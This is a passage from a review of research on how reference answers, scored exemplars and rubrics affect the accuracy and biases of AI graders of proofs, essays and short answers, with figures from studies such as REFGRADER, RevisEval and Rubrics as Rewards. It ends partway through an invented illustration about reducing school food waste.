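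The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The model also graded mistakes more severely than the assistants did and required students to write out steps that the course allowed them to skip. On the quality of the solution, it agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time, while undergraduate and graduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. On the last part of the question, the figures were 33% and 93%.

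The study had no condition without the instructor's solution, and a grader can mark down an unexpected answer even without an exemplar. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. Some models correctly refuted the statement, and AI graders marked them down for not proving it. Nearly all the leading graders gave 0.9 out of 1 to "proofs" of another false statement that relied on invented facts. These graders conformed to the question, so researchers can't attribute a low score to a reference unless they also grade the same answer without one.

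### Choosing a reference that fits the proof

Grading would be fairer if each proof had a reference that used the same method. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) try to provide one by collecting many known solutions to each problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum, a popular competition mathematics site. Gemini 2.5 Pro carries out the five steps of their method.

1. **Cluster.** It sorts the known solutions into groups that use similar methods.
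2. **Match.** It finds the group most similar to the candidate proof and takes its reference from there.
3. **Analyze.** It breaks the reference into main steps, each built on a key idea, and smaller substeps.
4. **Write a rubric.** It divides 7 points among the main steps and sets rules for partial credit.
5. **Grade.** It looks for errors in the candidate, compares the correct and incorrect parts with the rubric, and decides the score.

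If a forum user had posted a solution to the polynomial problem that used Newton's inequalities, the second step should find it, and the rubric would then include points for that argument. The clustering, analysis and rubrics don't depend on the candidate proof, so the model can prepare them once and reuse them.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the method on two sets of AI-written proofs that humans had scored. One had 385 proofs from MathArena, a site that tests models on new competitions, and the other had 90 proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 7-point scale.

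| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched reference and plain rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric weighted by how hard each idea is to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Both kinds of rubric combined | 1.50 | 1.36 |

A grader that gave every proof the average score would have had errors of 1.87 and 1.68, which are smaller than the single call's errors. The single call could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points. A matched reference alone helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from the rubric, and averaging scores from repeated grading did not produce similar gains.

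A milestone is an intermediate statement that the proof must establish, either as the reference states it or in an equivalent form. Grading by milestones should suit unusual proofs better than grading by a list of steps, since it doesn't matter how the proof reaches each milestone. The milestone version was the most accurate on MathArena and nearly tied for first on the shortlist. Combining milestones with weights for difficulty worked less well, perhaps because an idea's difficulty depends on the proof's approach, while the same milestone can often be used for different approaches.

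The experiment doesn't show how much the matching contributes. No version of the five-step method used a randomly chosen reference, so the gain might have been as large without the first two steps. The method also can't classify a proof as fitting none of the groups, so it assigns a proof with a new approach to the nearest group and grades it by that group's rubric.

The last step adds another risk because the model, besides looking for errors directly, counts any contradiction with the reference as an error in the candidate. This is logical if the two really contradict each other, since the reference is correct, but a difference in notation can look like a contradiction. For example, the reference for the polynomial problem uses factors of the form x + r. A student who uses x − r will get some coefficients with the opposite sign, although both are right.

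### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have compared graders' errors on valid proofs that use the reference's method with their errors on valid proofs that use a different one. The studies above report errors by grader, problem or proof quality, so they don't show whether unusual proofs fared worse.

ProofBench is public, so someone could label the method of each of its 94 valid proofs and compare how a reference changes the scores of the usual and unusual ones, though the sample is small. If 31 proofs were unusual, and the effect of the reference varied by about 2 points from proof to proof, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.9 points.

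The swapping test described earlier would be more efficient with one reference that uses the proof's own method and one that uses another. The groups of forum solutions that Mahdavi and colleagues collected could supply both. If someone has translated a proof into a proof-checking language such as Lean, a computer could confirm its validity without a reference.

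## What do scored exemplars change when AI marks student work?

A reference proof shows a grader one way to earn all 7 points, but not how many points a partial proof should earn. A scored exemplar shows both an answer and the points it earned. In the barometer prompt, for example, an answer that gave the principle but no method earned 2 points out of 5. However, a grader may then be biased toward the exemplar's grade as well as its wording.

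### How closely AI marks match human ones

Researchers usually report agreement on essay scores as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, most of them above 0.30. They planned to record whether each study used prompt engineering, which would include adding examples, but dropped this because the information was often missing or unclear. So we can't tell from their review whether exemplars explain any of the range.

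Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested recent models without exemplars. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked for students' degrees. The highest agreement with staff marks, measured by QWK, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three.

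All three models squeezed marks toward the middle, marking the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Because the models shared this error, averaging their marks didn't remove it. It persisted even though the prompts listed how common each grade was and GPT-5.4's prompt explicitly warned against squeezing. Scored exemplars are supposed to help a grader recognize top work, which knowing how many top grades to expect doesn't do.

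### Early experiments with graded essays

The first evidence suggested that exemplars help. *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on short essays by second-language writers. According to Corsi and colleagues, GPT-4 approached the agreement between human raters only when it had calibration examples, and even then it did worse than a conventional scoring model trained on graded essays.

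In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) got mixed results with two models that are now long obsolete. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received two graded essays, one from the lower part of the scale and one from the upper. Llama 2 received only one because it stopped responding when the prompt got too long. The table shows how well the models' scores correlated with those of two human raters on 100 opinion essays about computers and 200 stories about patience.

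| Grader | Task | Rater 1, without → with examples | Rater 2, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two examples | Opinion essay | 0.36 → 0.65 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| ChatGPT, two examples | Story | 0.28 → 0.50 | 0.23 → 0.47 |
| Llama 2, one example | Opinion essay | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| Llama 2, one example | Story | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

ChatGPT's gains are too large to be chance, but Llama's loss, measured on 100 essays, might be. Llama also saw fewer examples than ChatGPT. A single graded essay shows only one point on the scale, while two can show how a higher-scoring essay differs from a lower-scoring one. We therefore can't tell whether Llama was worse at using examples or had too few.

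It is also unclear what ChatGPT learned from the examples. In the full set of opinion essays, the first rater's scores correlated at 0.74 with essay length, while ChatGPT's scores without examples correlated at only 0.20. If the high-scoring example was much longer than the low-scoring one, ChatGPT could have moved closer to the raters just by rewarding length. Charney had the same worry about human raters. Measuring how strongly ChatGPT's scores correlated with length before and after it saw the examples would help to settle this.

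### Better ranking or a shifted scale

An AI grader's agreement with people can improve because it gets better at telling good essays from bad ones, or because it stops being too harsh or too generous. Suppose human raters give equal numbers of essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and an AI grader gives every essay exactly one point less. The AI ranks the essays in the same order as the humans do, but its scores never match theirs, and its QWK is 0.71. An exemplar that made it one point more generous would raise its QWK to 1, as would simply adding a point to every score, but neither would improve its judgment.

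Spearman's rank correlation ignores such shifts, so comparing it with QWK helps separate the two kinds of improvement. Where a grader sets its scale still matters, because a one-point shift can fail a student even when the ranking is correct.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that scored exemplars brought AI marks for physics essays much closer to human marks but did not improve the ranking of the essays. Without exemplars, the models marked too harshly. Exemplars greatly reduced the average error, but the rank correlation between a committee of models and the human markers was only 0.03 across 55 scripts, about what random marking would produce. The correlation was already poor without exemplars, at about 0.1.

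The correlation was weak partly because the human markers' own rankings were very unreliable. No grader could have correlated strongly with them, so the models may have ranked the essays better than the figure suggests. The study is more useful as a warning about average error, which fell sharply with no sign that ranking improved.

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, had a much more reliable benchmark of 1,500 stories by American students in grades 6 to 8. Trained raters had scored the stories from 0 to 4, with a QWK of about 0.95 between raters. GPT-OSS-120B scored them with either a plain prompt or a structured one that set out what the score should measure, what the task required and what counted as evidence. Each prompt was tested with and without scored exemplars. The table averages the results for the three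 grades.

| Prompt | Exact agreement | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no exemplars | 46% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Plain, with exemplars | 48% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Structured, no exemplars | 53% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Structured, with explained exemplars | 70% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With the plain prompt, exemplars raised QWK by 0.07 but rank correlation by only 0.03, so much of the benefit probably came from the model using the scale better. It still made mistakes with the scale. Of the stories that deserved 3 or 4 points, it gave more a 2 than the correct score.

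With the structured prompt, QWK rose by 0.14 and the rank correlation by 0.10, so the model also became better at distinguishing stronger stories from weaker ones. This prompt had one exemplar for each score from 0 to 4. Each came with an explanation of the evidence in the story and how the rubric applied to it, much like the notes on human anchor papers, so the model didn't have to infer from the grade alone which features had earned it.

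The explanations may account for only part of the gain, since Xiong and colleagues also attribute it to choosing the exemplars according to principles rather than convenience. If the human raters trained on the same five stories, sharing exemplars with them could also explain part of the gain.

### Which essays, and in what order

In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 72 essays. The essays came from a test of English as a foreign language, and experts had rated equal numbers of them high, medium and low. The prompts included up to three example essays, in every possible order of grades, such as "high, low, low" and "low, low, high". Yoshida used three different sets of examples for each order so that one unusual essay would not determine the result.

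GPT-3.5's scores leaned toward the grade of the last example. For the January 2024 version, Yoshida's regression implies that ending with a high-scoring example instead of a low-scoring one, with the same mix of grades, raised scores by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This is an error, because the order of the examples contains no information about the essay. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the effect was only about 0.06 points.

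Yoshida also reports that scores shift toward the most common grade among the examples, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one version of GPT-3.5, adding low-scoring examples slightly raised the scores, perhaps because the essay being marked looked better in comparison.

Well-chosen examples let GPT-3.5 outperform some versions of GPT-4, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 did best with no examples. These rankings no longer matter, but they are a good reason to retest exemplars whenever the model changes, because examples that helped the old model could make the new one worse.

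Another approach is to choose different examples for each essay. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) gave GPT-4 three graded essays as examples, and GPT-4 consistently graded better with the three most similar to the essay being marked than with randomly chosen essays of various levels. Similar essays may make flaws easier to compare. But they may also have earned similar grades to that essay, so a model could improve by repeating their average grade while making little use of the essay itself.

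### The pull of the attached grade

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders drift toward an exemplar's grade. (This is a different Li from the one who reviewed essay scoring.) They had noticed the problem while grading a financial assistant's responses, when adding a single example of a 4-point response changed the scores of unrelated responses.

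The main test used about 4,800 chatbot responses from two benchmarks, which people had scored from 1 to 5. Each question already had a reference answer worth 5 points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote further answers intended to earn 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, and checked each other's answers against the rubric. Five models then graded the responses with either no reference answer or one reference answer and its score.

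Adding a 5-point reference changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the grader and the benchmark. Many of these changes were improvements, since graders' scores correlated best with human scores when they had a 5-point reference. Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 also changed 22% to 46% of scores, although it added no information.

More worryingly, when the reference answer was worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to its grade. If a 2-point reference only clarified the scale, it should help a grader tell 2-point answers from 3-point ones, not make it give more 2s regardless of the answer. This differs from similarity bias because the answer being graded need not resemble the reference.

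The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the grade, because the reference text changed too. A cleaner test would show the same text labelled "2 points" to some graders and "4 points" to others. The text has only one true level of quality, so graders that followed their labels would have to apply different standards.

Li and colleagues recommend using only a 5-point reference. That makes sense for rating chatbots, but it leaves out the information about partial credit that makes scored exemplars useful to teachers. Showing one exemplar at every level, as Xiong and colleagues did, may suit student work better. No single grade then stands out, although Yoshida's results suggest that the last exemplar in the list could still matter.

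### Anchoring on an earlier score

A visible grade's influence is harder to excuse when the grade belongs to the answer being marked. Murphy found that human examiners' marks correlated more closely when the examiners could see the original marks and comments. Exam boards could create the same problem by showing an AI grader the mark they want it to check.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 AI-written texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

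Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The revision label may explain part of the drop. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the text was labelled a revision, and 4.36 when an attempt number and an earlier score were also included.

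On that text, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to being told that the text had already failed than a pull toward a particular number. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, which is closer to anchoring in the usual sense.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier score didn't reliably work. On the same summary, the drop was 0.43 points without a warning and 0.46 with one. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63. The warning worked better on business messages that another model had sorted correctly into categories. A false earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, but only to 74% with the warning. Neither test used student work, and the warning about scores was tested on only one text, so a marker who wants an independent second opinion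 would do better to hide the first mark.

### Short answers and the cost of an omission

Answers of a sentence or two seem easier to mark, and the usual exemplar for them is a reference answer without a grade. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Performance Of The Pre-trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, notes that researchers had worked on automated short-answer marking for over a decade and that carefully trained models had steadily improved. In SemEval-2013 Task 7, a research competition, systems compared students' answers to science questions with reference answers and classified each student's answer as correct, incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant or not about the subject.

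The simplest scorers counted shared words, so they had the same weaknesses as BLEU. For example, a teacher might ask students why a barometer reads lower on a roof than in the street.

| Answer | Words shared with the reference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: There is less air above the roof than above the street. | – | Yes |
| Higher up, a shorter column of gas presses down. | None | Yes |
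| There is less air above the street than above the roof. | All | No |

A word counter would reject the correct paraphrase and give the wrong answer a perfect score. Adding synonyms would help with "gas" and "air", but scoring the third answer also requires identifying which place has less air above it.

Language models can compare meanings, so a good one should have little difficulty with a correct answer worded differently from the exemplar or a wrong answer that resembles it. The audit of *Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark of questions that people find easy, found few rejected answers that might have been right, which suggests that harmless rewording is now a minor problem on simple factual questions. Wrong answers that resemble the exemplar are still a risk with weaker graders. The small models that Ospanov and colleagues tested gave much higher scores to flawed copies of a proof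 when they could see the original.

Longer answers raise a different problem, because a grader may understand the reference answer perfectly and still not know how many marks to deduct for an omission. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 answers to three questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the official marking rules and a reference answer. On two of the questions, the examiners agreed well with one another, and so did the models.

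They disagreed about the third. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules didn't say how to mark them. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the other gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the 6 to 8 range. None consistently matched the strict examiner, and larger or more expensive models were no more likely to do so.

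The models' agreement doesn't show that the generous examiners were right, because the reference showed only that the section belonged in the answer, not how serious a mistake it was to leave it out. A scored exemplar could settle how to mark the omission. If the exam board showed everyone an answer without the section and gave it 7 points, examiners and models would probably converge on 7, and if it gave the same answer 1 point, they might converge on 1. Agreement would rise in both cases, so it can't show whether lawyers who forget the decisive section deserve to pass, which is for the exam board to decide.

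### Second-language and creative writing

Much of the evidence on AI essay scoring comes from people writing in a second language. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review that reported the writers' language background, 31 used essays by second-language writers. Exemplars by fluent writers could lead an AI grader to mark down harmless differences in phrasing. Testing this requires comparing exemplars by different kinds of writers, as Xi and Mollaun did with human raters of speech.

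*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) offers a small clue about whose standard the exemplars convey. Seven models scored emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. One of the two human raters chose the examples for the prompts from the exam board's website or from work that this rater had scored. If the models had mainly learned that rater's preferences, they should have agreed more with that rater than with the other, but only three did. GPT-4o's QWK was 0.86 with the rater who chose the examples and 0.90 with the other, while the two raters' QWK with each other was 0.87.

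Thirty emails are too few to rule out a modest preference. Every model had examples, so we don't know how well they would have marked without them. The models also varied greatly. Gemini 1.5 reached a QWK of only 0.44 with the first rater, so suitable examples did not guarantee good marking.

The best evidence on creative work comes from the stories that Xiong and colleagues used. Students had to continue or retell a narrative, in one case from another character's point of view, so good answers could differ considerably. With explained exemplars, 6% of the model's scores were two or more points away from the human score, compared with 13% under the same structured prompt without them. If the human raters treated unusual stories fairly, the exemplars can't have caused errors that large on more than 6% of stories. Smaller penalties for unusual stories could be more common, since another 24%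 of scores were off by one point, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 4.

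## Which ways of using exemplars keep the gain and limit conformity?

Flexible instructions and a source text can help a grader recognize harmless differences from the exemplar. Developers can also build exemplars so that fewer such differences arise, or have unusual answers graded twice.

### Revising the answer into its own reference

Ma and colleagues had translators correct each machine translation and used the corrected version as its reference, so that the two would differ only where the original had real mistakes. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to produce such references in two steps.

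1. **Revise.** The model gets the question, the candidate answer and the grading criteria, and improves the answer. If the answer is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
2. **Grade.** A grader gets the question, the original answer and the revised version as its reference, and scores the original.

For the stopwatch answer, a good reviser might add the formula for falling bodies and suggest averaging several drops. The grader would then compare the answer with a fuller account of the same method, and air pressure would never come up.

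When the grader has to choose between two answers, the reviser improves a randomly chosen one and draws ideas from the other. Zhang and colleagues also tried revising each answer separately, but the revised text then biased the grading toward the answer it came from (similarity bias).

The table shows their results for GPT-4 as both reviser and grader. The first three rows give the share of choices that matched human preferences, and the others give the rank correlation with human scores. The ordinary reference was GPT-4's own answer in the first three rows and a human-written text in the rest.

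| Task | No reference | Ordinary reference | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat) | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (varied instructions) | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar (misleading answers) | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| Summaries | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Translations | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Story endings | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Story endings can vary the most, and the human reference clearly hurt grading on them. The revised answer removed that harm but was only slightly better than no reference. The gain on AlpacaFarm is also uncertain. Using the revised answer changed about 23% of the 501 verdicts, so a net gain of two points means roughly 62 verdicts became right and 52 became wrong. On LLMBar, by the same calculation, about 49 became right and 22 became wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

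The method takes two model calls per grading, and the reference can't be reused for other answers. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because a vote over three GPT-4 gradings without a reference scored only 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9% on the three preference tests.

The main risk is that the reviser misses an error. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the grader compares two answers, since a reference that keeps one answer's error but also includes the other's strengths is about equally close to both. That argument doesn't cover scoring a single answer, because if the reviser leaves a false claim in place, the answer matches its reference on that point and the grader has less reason to question it.

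Revisers miss a lot. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), human checkers compared 22 research papers with versions revised under a language model's guidance. The revisions dealt with only 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could have addressed. Kumar and colleagues found that revision can even make an answer worse if the error report comes from a grader that lacked the necessary information. That grader listed at least 12 supposed defects in 397 of 1,080 responses.

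A reviser could also replace a good idea with a conventional one. If it doesn't recognize the stopwatch method, it may "correct" the answer to use air pressure, which produces a reference with the same bias as an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. GPT-4o's average correctness rating for the LLMBar texts rose from about 3.2 out of 5 before revision to 4.75 after, but a model may overlook the same errors when rating as when revising.

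Revising an answer to use as the reference still seems safer than having a grader write its own from scratch. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 69.4% of the time without a reference, 60.3% with its own answer as the reference, and 70.9% with a revised answer.

### Several references, or one in different words

Another approach is to show the grader more of the possible good answers. Translation researchers found that extra reference translations help only if they differ in the right way.

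In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) compared several reference translations for scoring the 22 English–German systems in the 2019 WMT competition. Professional linguists wrote a second translation of each sentence, and others paraphrased both translations. The researchers then measured how well BLEU scores ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of systems are in the right order.

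| Reference | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations together | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Both paraphrases together | 0.79 |
| All four | 0.75 |

The two translations probably had the same weakness because human translators tend to follow the sentence structure of the source. Scoring against the second translation therefore rewards many of the same word sequences as scoring against the first. Paraphrasing broke this pattern only when the linguists were told to change as much as possible. An earlier trial with milder instructions had made little difference.

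BLEU scores against the paraphrases were much lower, about 15 instead of 44 for the best systems, because common phrases such as "he said" no longer matched. The remaining matches were more often about meaning, such as the strength of an earthquake. The improvement from 0.72 to 0.79 means that only about eight more of the 231 pairs were in the right order, but on the 2018 systems the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

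An AI grader can already match sentences that differ only in wording, so it should gain less from paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method that paraphrases a human reference ten times, grades the answer against each version and averages the scores. GPT-4's rank correlation with people rose from 0.40 to 0.44 on summaries, which beat their own revision method. On story endings, where all ten paraphrases have the same plot, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, still below the 0.33 without a reference. Some of the gain may also come from averaging ten scores, which the study didn't test separately by grading ten times with the same reference.

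References from different writers can add new content. Shi and colleagues gave their 11 smaller graders references written by several leading models, on four of their five datasets. Each grader either judged a pair once per reference and took the majority verdict, or saw three references in one prompt.

| How graders used the references | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guided prompt, one reference | 78.2% |
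| Guided prompt, vote across references | 78.9% |
| Pick the more similar response, one reference | 77.0% |
| Pick the more similar response, vote across references | 77.9% |
| Three references in one prompt, overall similarity | 76.2% |
| Three references in one prompt, closest match to any | 74.8% |

Voting helped by less than a point and required a separate grading for each reference. Putting three references in one prompt made the graders worse. Most of that loss came from deliberately misleading responses, perhaps because a bad response could resemble any of the three references. The small graders may also have struggled with the longer prompt.

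These averages don't show what happened to unusual answers, for which the choice of rule matters. Suppose two references use the pressure method and one uses the stopwatch. A majority vote would still reject the stopwatch answer two to one, while a closest-match rule would credit it. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) uses the closest match to grade reasoning in science and mathematics problems, because a sound solution could score poorly against one reference and well against another. Mahdavi and colleagues also choose a matching reference for each proof.

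In the variance model, the average score of three graders who share the harmful exemplar correlates with quality at 0.65. If each grader has a different exemplar of that kind and the effects of resemblance are unrelated across graders, the correlation rises to 0.77, because averaging then also reduces the error from resemblance. Three graders with no exemplar would reach 0.87, so varying a harmful kind of exemplar reduces the harm, but using none is still better.

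### Turning an exemplar into criteria

A list of criteria can keep what matters in an exemplar and drop the rest. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each question with its reference answer and write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. They then had an AI grader use these rubrics to reward a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, during training on about 3,500 medical questions. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other questions, using rubrics written by doctors.

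| What the grader used during training | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
| Reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

The rubric written from the reference worked better than the reference itself. Its lead of about one point over the doctors' rubrics means little, because what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. A better rubric writer could partly make up for a missing reference. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one led to a score of 34.2%.

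These scores measure the trained model, so they are only indirect evidence about the grader. The test also used rubrics, which may favor models trained with them. In a more direct test, rubrics helped graders prefer answers that doctors had approved over altered versions of the same answers. But that test included no good answers that took a different approach.

One of the published examples shows how a rubric can be as narrow as the reference answer it is based on. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference calculates a total deficit of 780 units, explains that correcting it all at once is risky, and recommends about 150. The rubric rates the figure of about 150 as "essential" but the explanation for a partial correction as only "important". Under the numerical weights that Gunjal and colleagues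 used in one version of their method, an answer that argued for a different cautious dose would lose almost a fifth of the marks.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) later ran into the same problem in *Rubricon*, where they had a model compare candidate answers with an expert's answer and turn the faults it found into criteria. They dropped this step because the criteria tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements. They don't report how often this happened.

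The final method removes a criterion if a weak model's answers pass it clearly more often than a strong model's. This catches criteria that reward the wrong thing, but probably not narrow ones. If the reference contains an odd detail that neither model mentions, both models fail the criterion based on it equally, so it stays in the rubric.

Instructions to the rubric writer can help limit conformity. *ARES* (2026) has the writer describe the concept or reasoning step to check, and forbids requiring particular words unless the task is about wording. The prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), however, calls the reference authoritative and asks for penalties when an answer falls short of its quality. Under either instruction, the writer must still decide whether "uses air pressure" is a concept the answer needs or just one examiner's choice.

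Testing the criteria on other good answers can show which ones are too narrow. "Uses air pressure" is too narrow, for example, if a sound answer that uses a stopwatch fails it. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses alternative answers to remove unnecessary criteria. When the worse of two responses was longer or more elaborately formatted, graders using its rubrics chose correctly more often than those using rubrics made without the alternatives. That result concerns style, so it doesn't show whether the approach helps with answers that use unusual methods.

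*RubricCraft* (2026) instead had three different models attempt each of 259 spreadsheet tasks, and changed 29 rubrics after checking where the results conflicted with them. On 27 tasks, the repaired rubrics covered 48.6% of what the task required, up from 38.5%, while repairs based on a single attempt brought no gain. AI reviewers audited 19 repairs that the single attempt had missed and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. In 11 cases the reference was wrong. Comparing several attempts can therefore expose mistakes in a reference and criteria that are too narrow, although models that share a misconception could also introduce errors into a correct reference.

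Making a rubric better at separating answers can make it narrower. *C2* (2026) trained a model to write more discriminating rubrics, and the share with excessive requirements rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, though that is only five more out of 80 and may be chance. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal exam grading, notes that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, but that the rubric writer in those comparisons had no reference solution.

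### Showing different routes to the same grade

Scored exemplars are a simpler way to show that a method is optional. For the barometer question, an examiner could give 5 points to an answer that uses air pressure, 5 to one that compares shadows, and 2 to one that uses air pressure but gets the calculation wrong. Together, these could show the grader that an answer doesn't need air pressure to earn full marks and that using it doesn't guarantee them. Without the weak pressure answer, the grader might only add comparing shadows to the methods it accepts.

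Nobody seems to have compared how AI graders perform with exemplars that earn the same grade in the same way and with exemplars that earn it in different ways. The closest evidence is about human raters of spoken English, who improved when their training samples gave more prominence to the kinds of speakers they would score. Xiong and colleagues showed an AI grader one story at each score, which illustrates the scale but not how stories with the same score can differ.

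A good test would include valid answers that use a method absent from every exemplar. If the exemplars use the shadow method, a grader that improves only on shadow answers has learned one more pattern, while one that also improves on stopwatch answers has learned something about what makes a method acceptable.

The main difficulty is finding the exemplars, since range-finding panels tend to discard papers their members disagree on. More exemplars also lengthen the prompt, and some models' scores shift toward the last exemplar's grade. An examiner could check for this by reordering the exemplars.

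Criteria can also represent different approaches. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of AI tutors for students with challenging behavior, builds its rubrics from strategies that worked for a particular student. A response succeeds if it satisfies any one criterion. Requiring several could reward vague responses that mention everything over those that apply one strategy well. However, a long response has more chances to satisfy one criterion, even if the rest of its advice is poor.

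### A second grading for unusual answers

Even varied exemplars won't cover every kind of good answer. To find good answers that were marked down for this reason, an examiner can take the low-scoring answers that don't resemble any exemplar and send them to a second grader that hasn't seen the exemplars. If the two graders disagree, a person decides the score.

Suppose a grader with a reference rejects 200 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of the rejected answers are good but unusual. A second grader, without the reference, checks those 200 and accepts 90% of the good answers and 30% of the 140 poor ones. This recovers 54 good answers but also lets through 42 poor ones, a real risk because graders without a reference tend to be generous. If a person settles the disagreements, they read only 96 answers, although six good ones remain rejected.

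*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses a similar procedure. When a model's correction of a sentence differs from the official one, two AI graders decide whether the official version is better, the model's is better, or both are equally valid. If the graders disagree, two people decide. The AI graders see the official correction, so they could still be biased toward it, but they can at least judge both versions equally valid.

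*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) also lets its AI graders label a difference a valid variation. They check English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, against the source text and three reference translations. A related paper, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), uses a translation's distance from other models' translations as one sign that it may need review. Distance can't show whether a translation is wrong or just unusual, so it is better used to choose which translations to check than to lower their scores.

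A cheaper version has no human reviewer. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) grades difficult answers with both a fixed rubric, based on the steps of standard solutions, and a flexible one that can credit uncommon methods. It keeps the higher score and reports that the results were more stable and closer to human marks. But taking the higher of two scores favors errors that raise the mark. If both scores are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one mark, the higher one will be about 0.56 marks too generous on average.

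A second grading can also fail because both graders make the same mistakes, as AI graders often do. If only rejected answers are graded again, poor answers that resemble the exemplar will still be accepted. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would show how common such answers are.

The disagreements can improve later grading. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which people work out whether each disagreement came from a wrong human label, an unclear guideline or the AI grader, and fix the cause. They also add settled cases to the examples used to test human raters. An exam board could likewise add settled answers to its exemplars, so that accepting one student's stopwatch answer helps the next student who gives it.

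### An illustration

The following example and its scores are invented. An exam asks students to propose one way a school could reduce the food its pupils waste at lunch and explain why it would work. The only reference answer is to let pupils choose smaller portions, because many servings are too large to finish.

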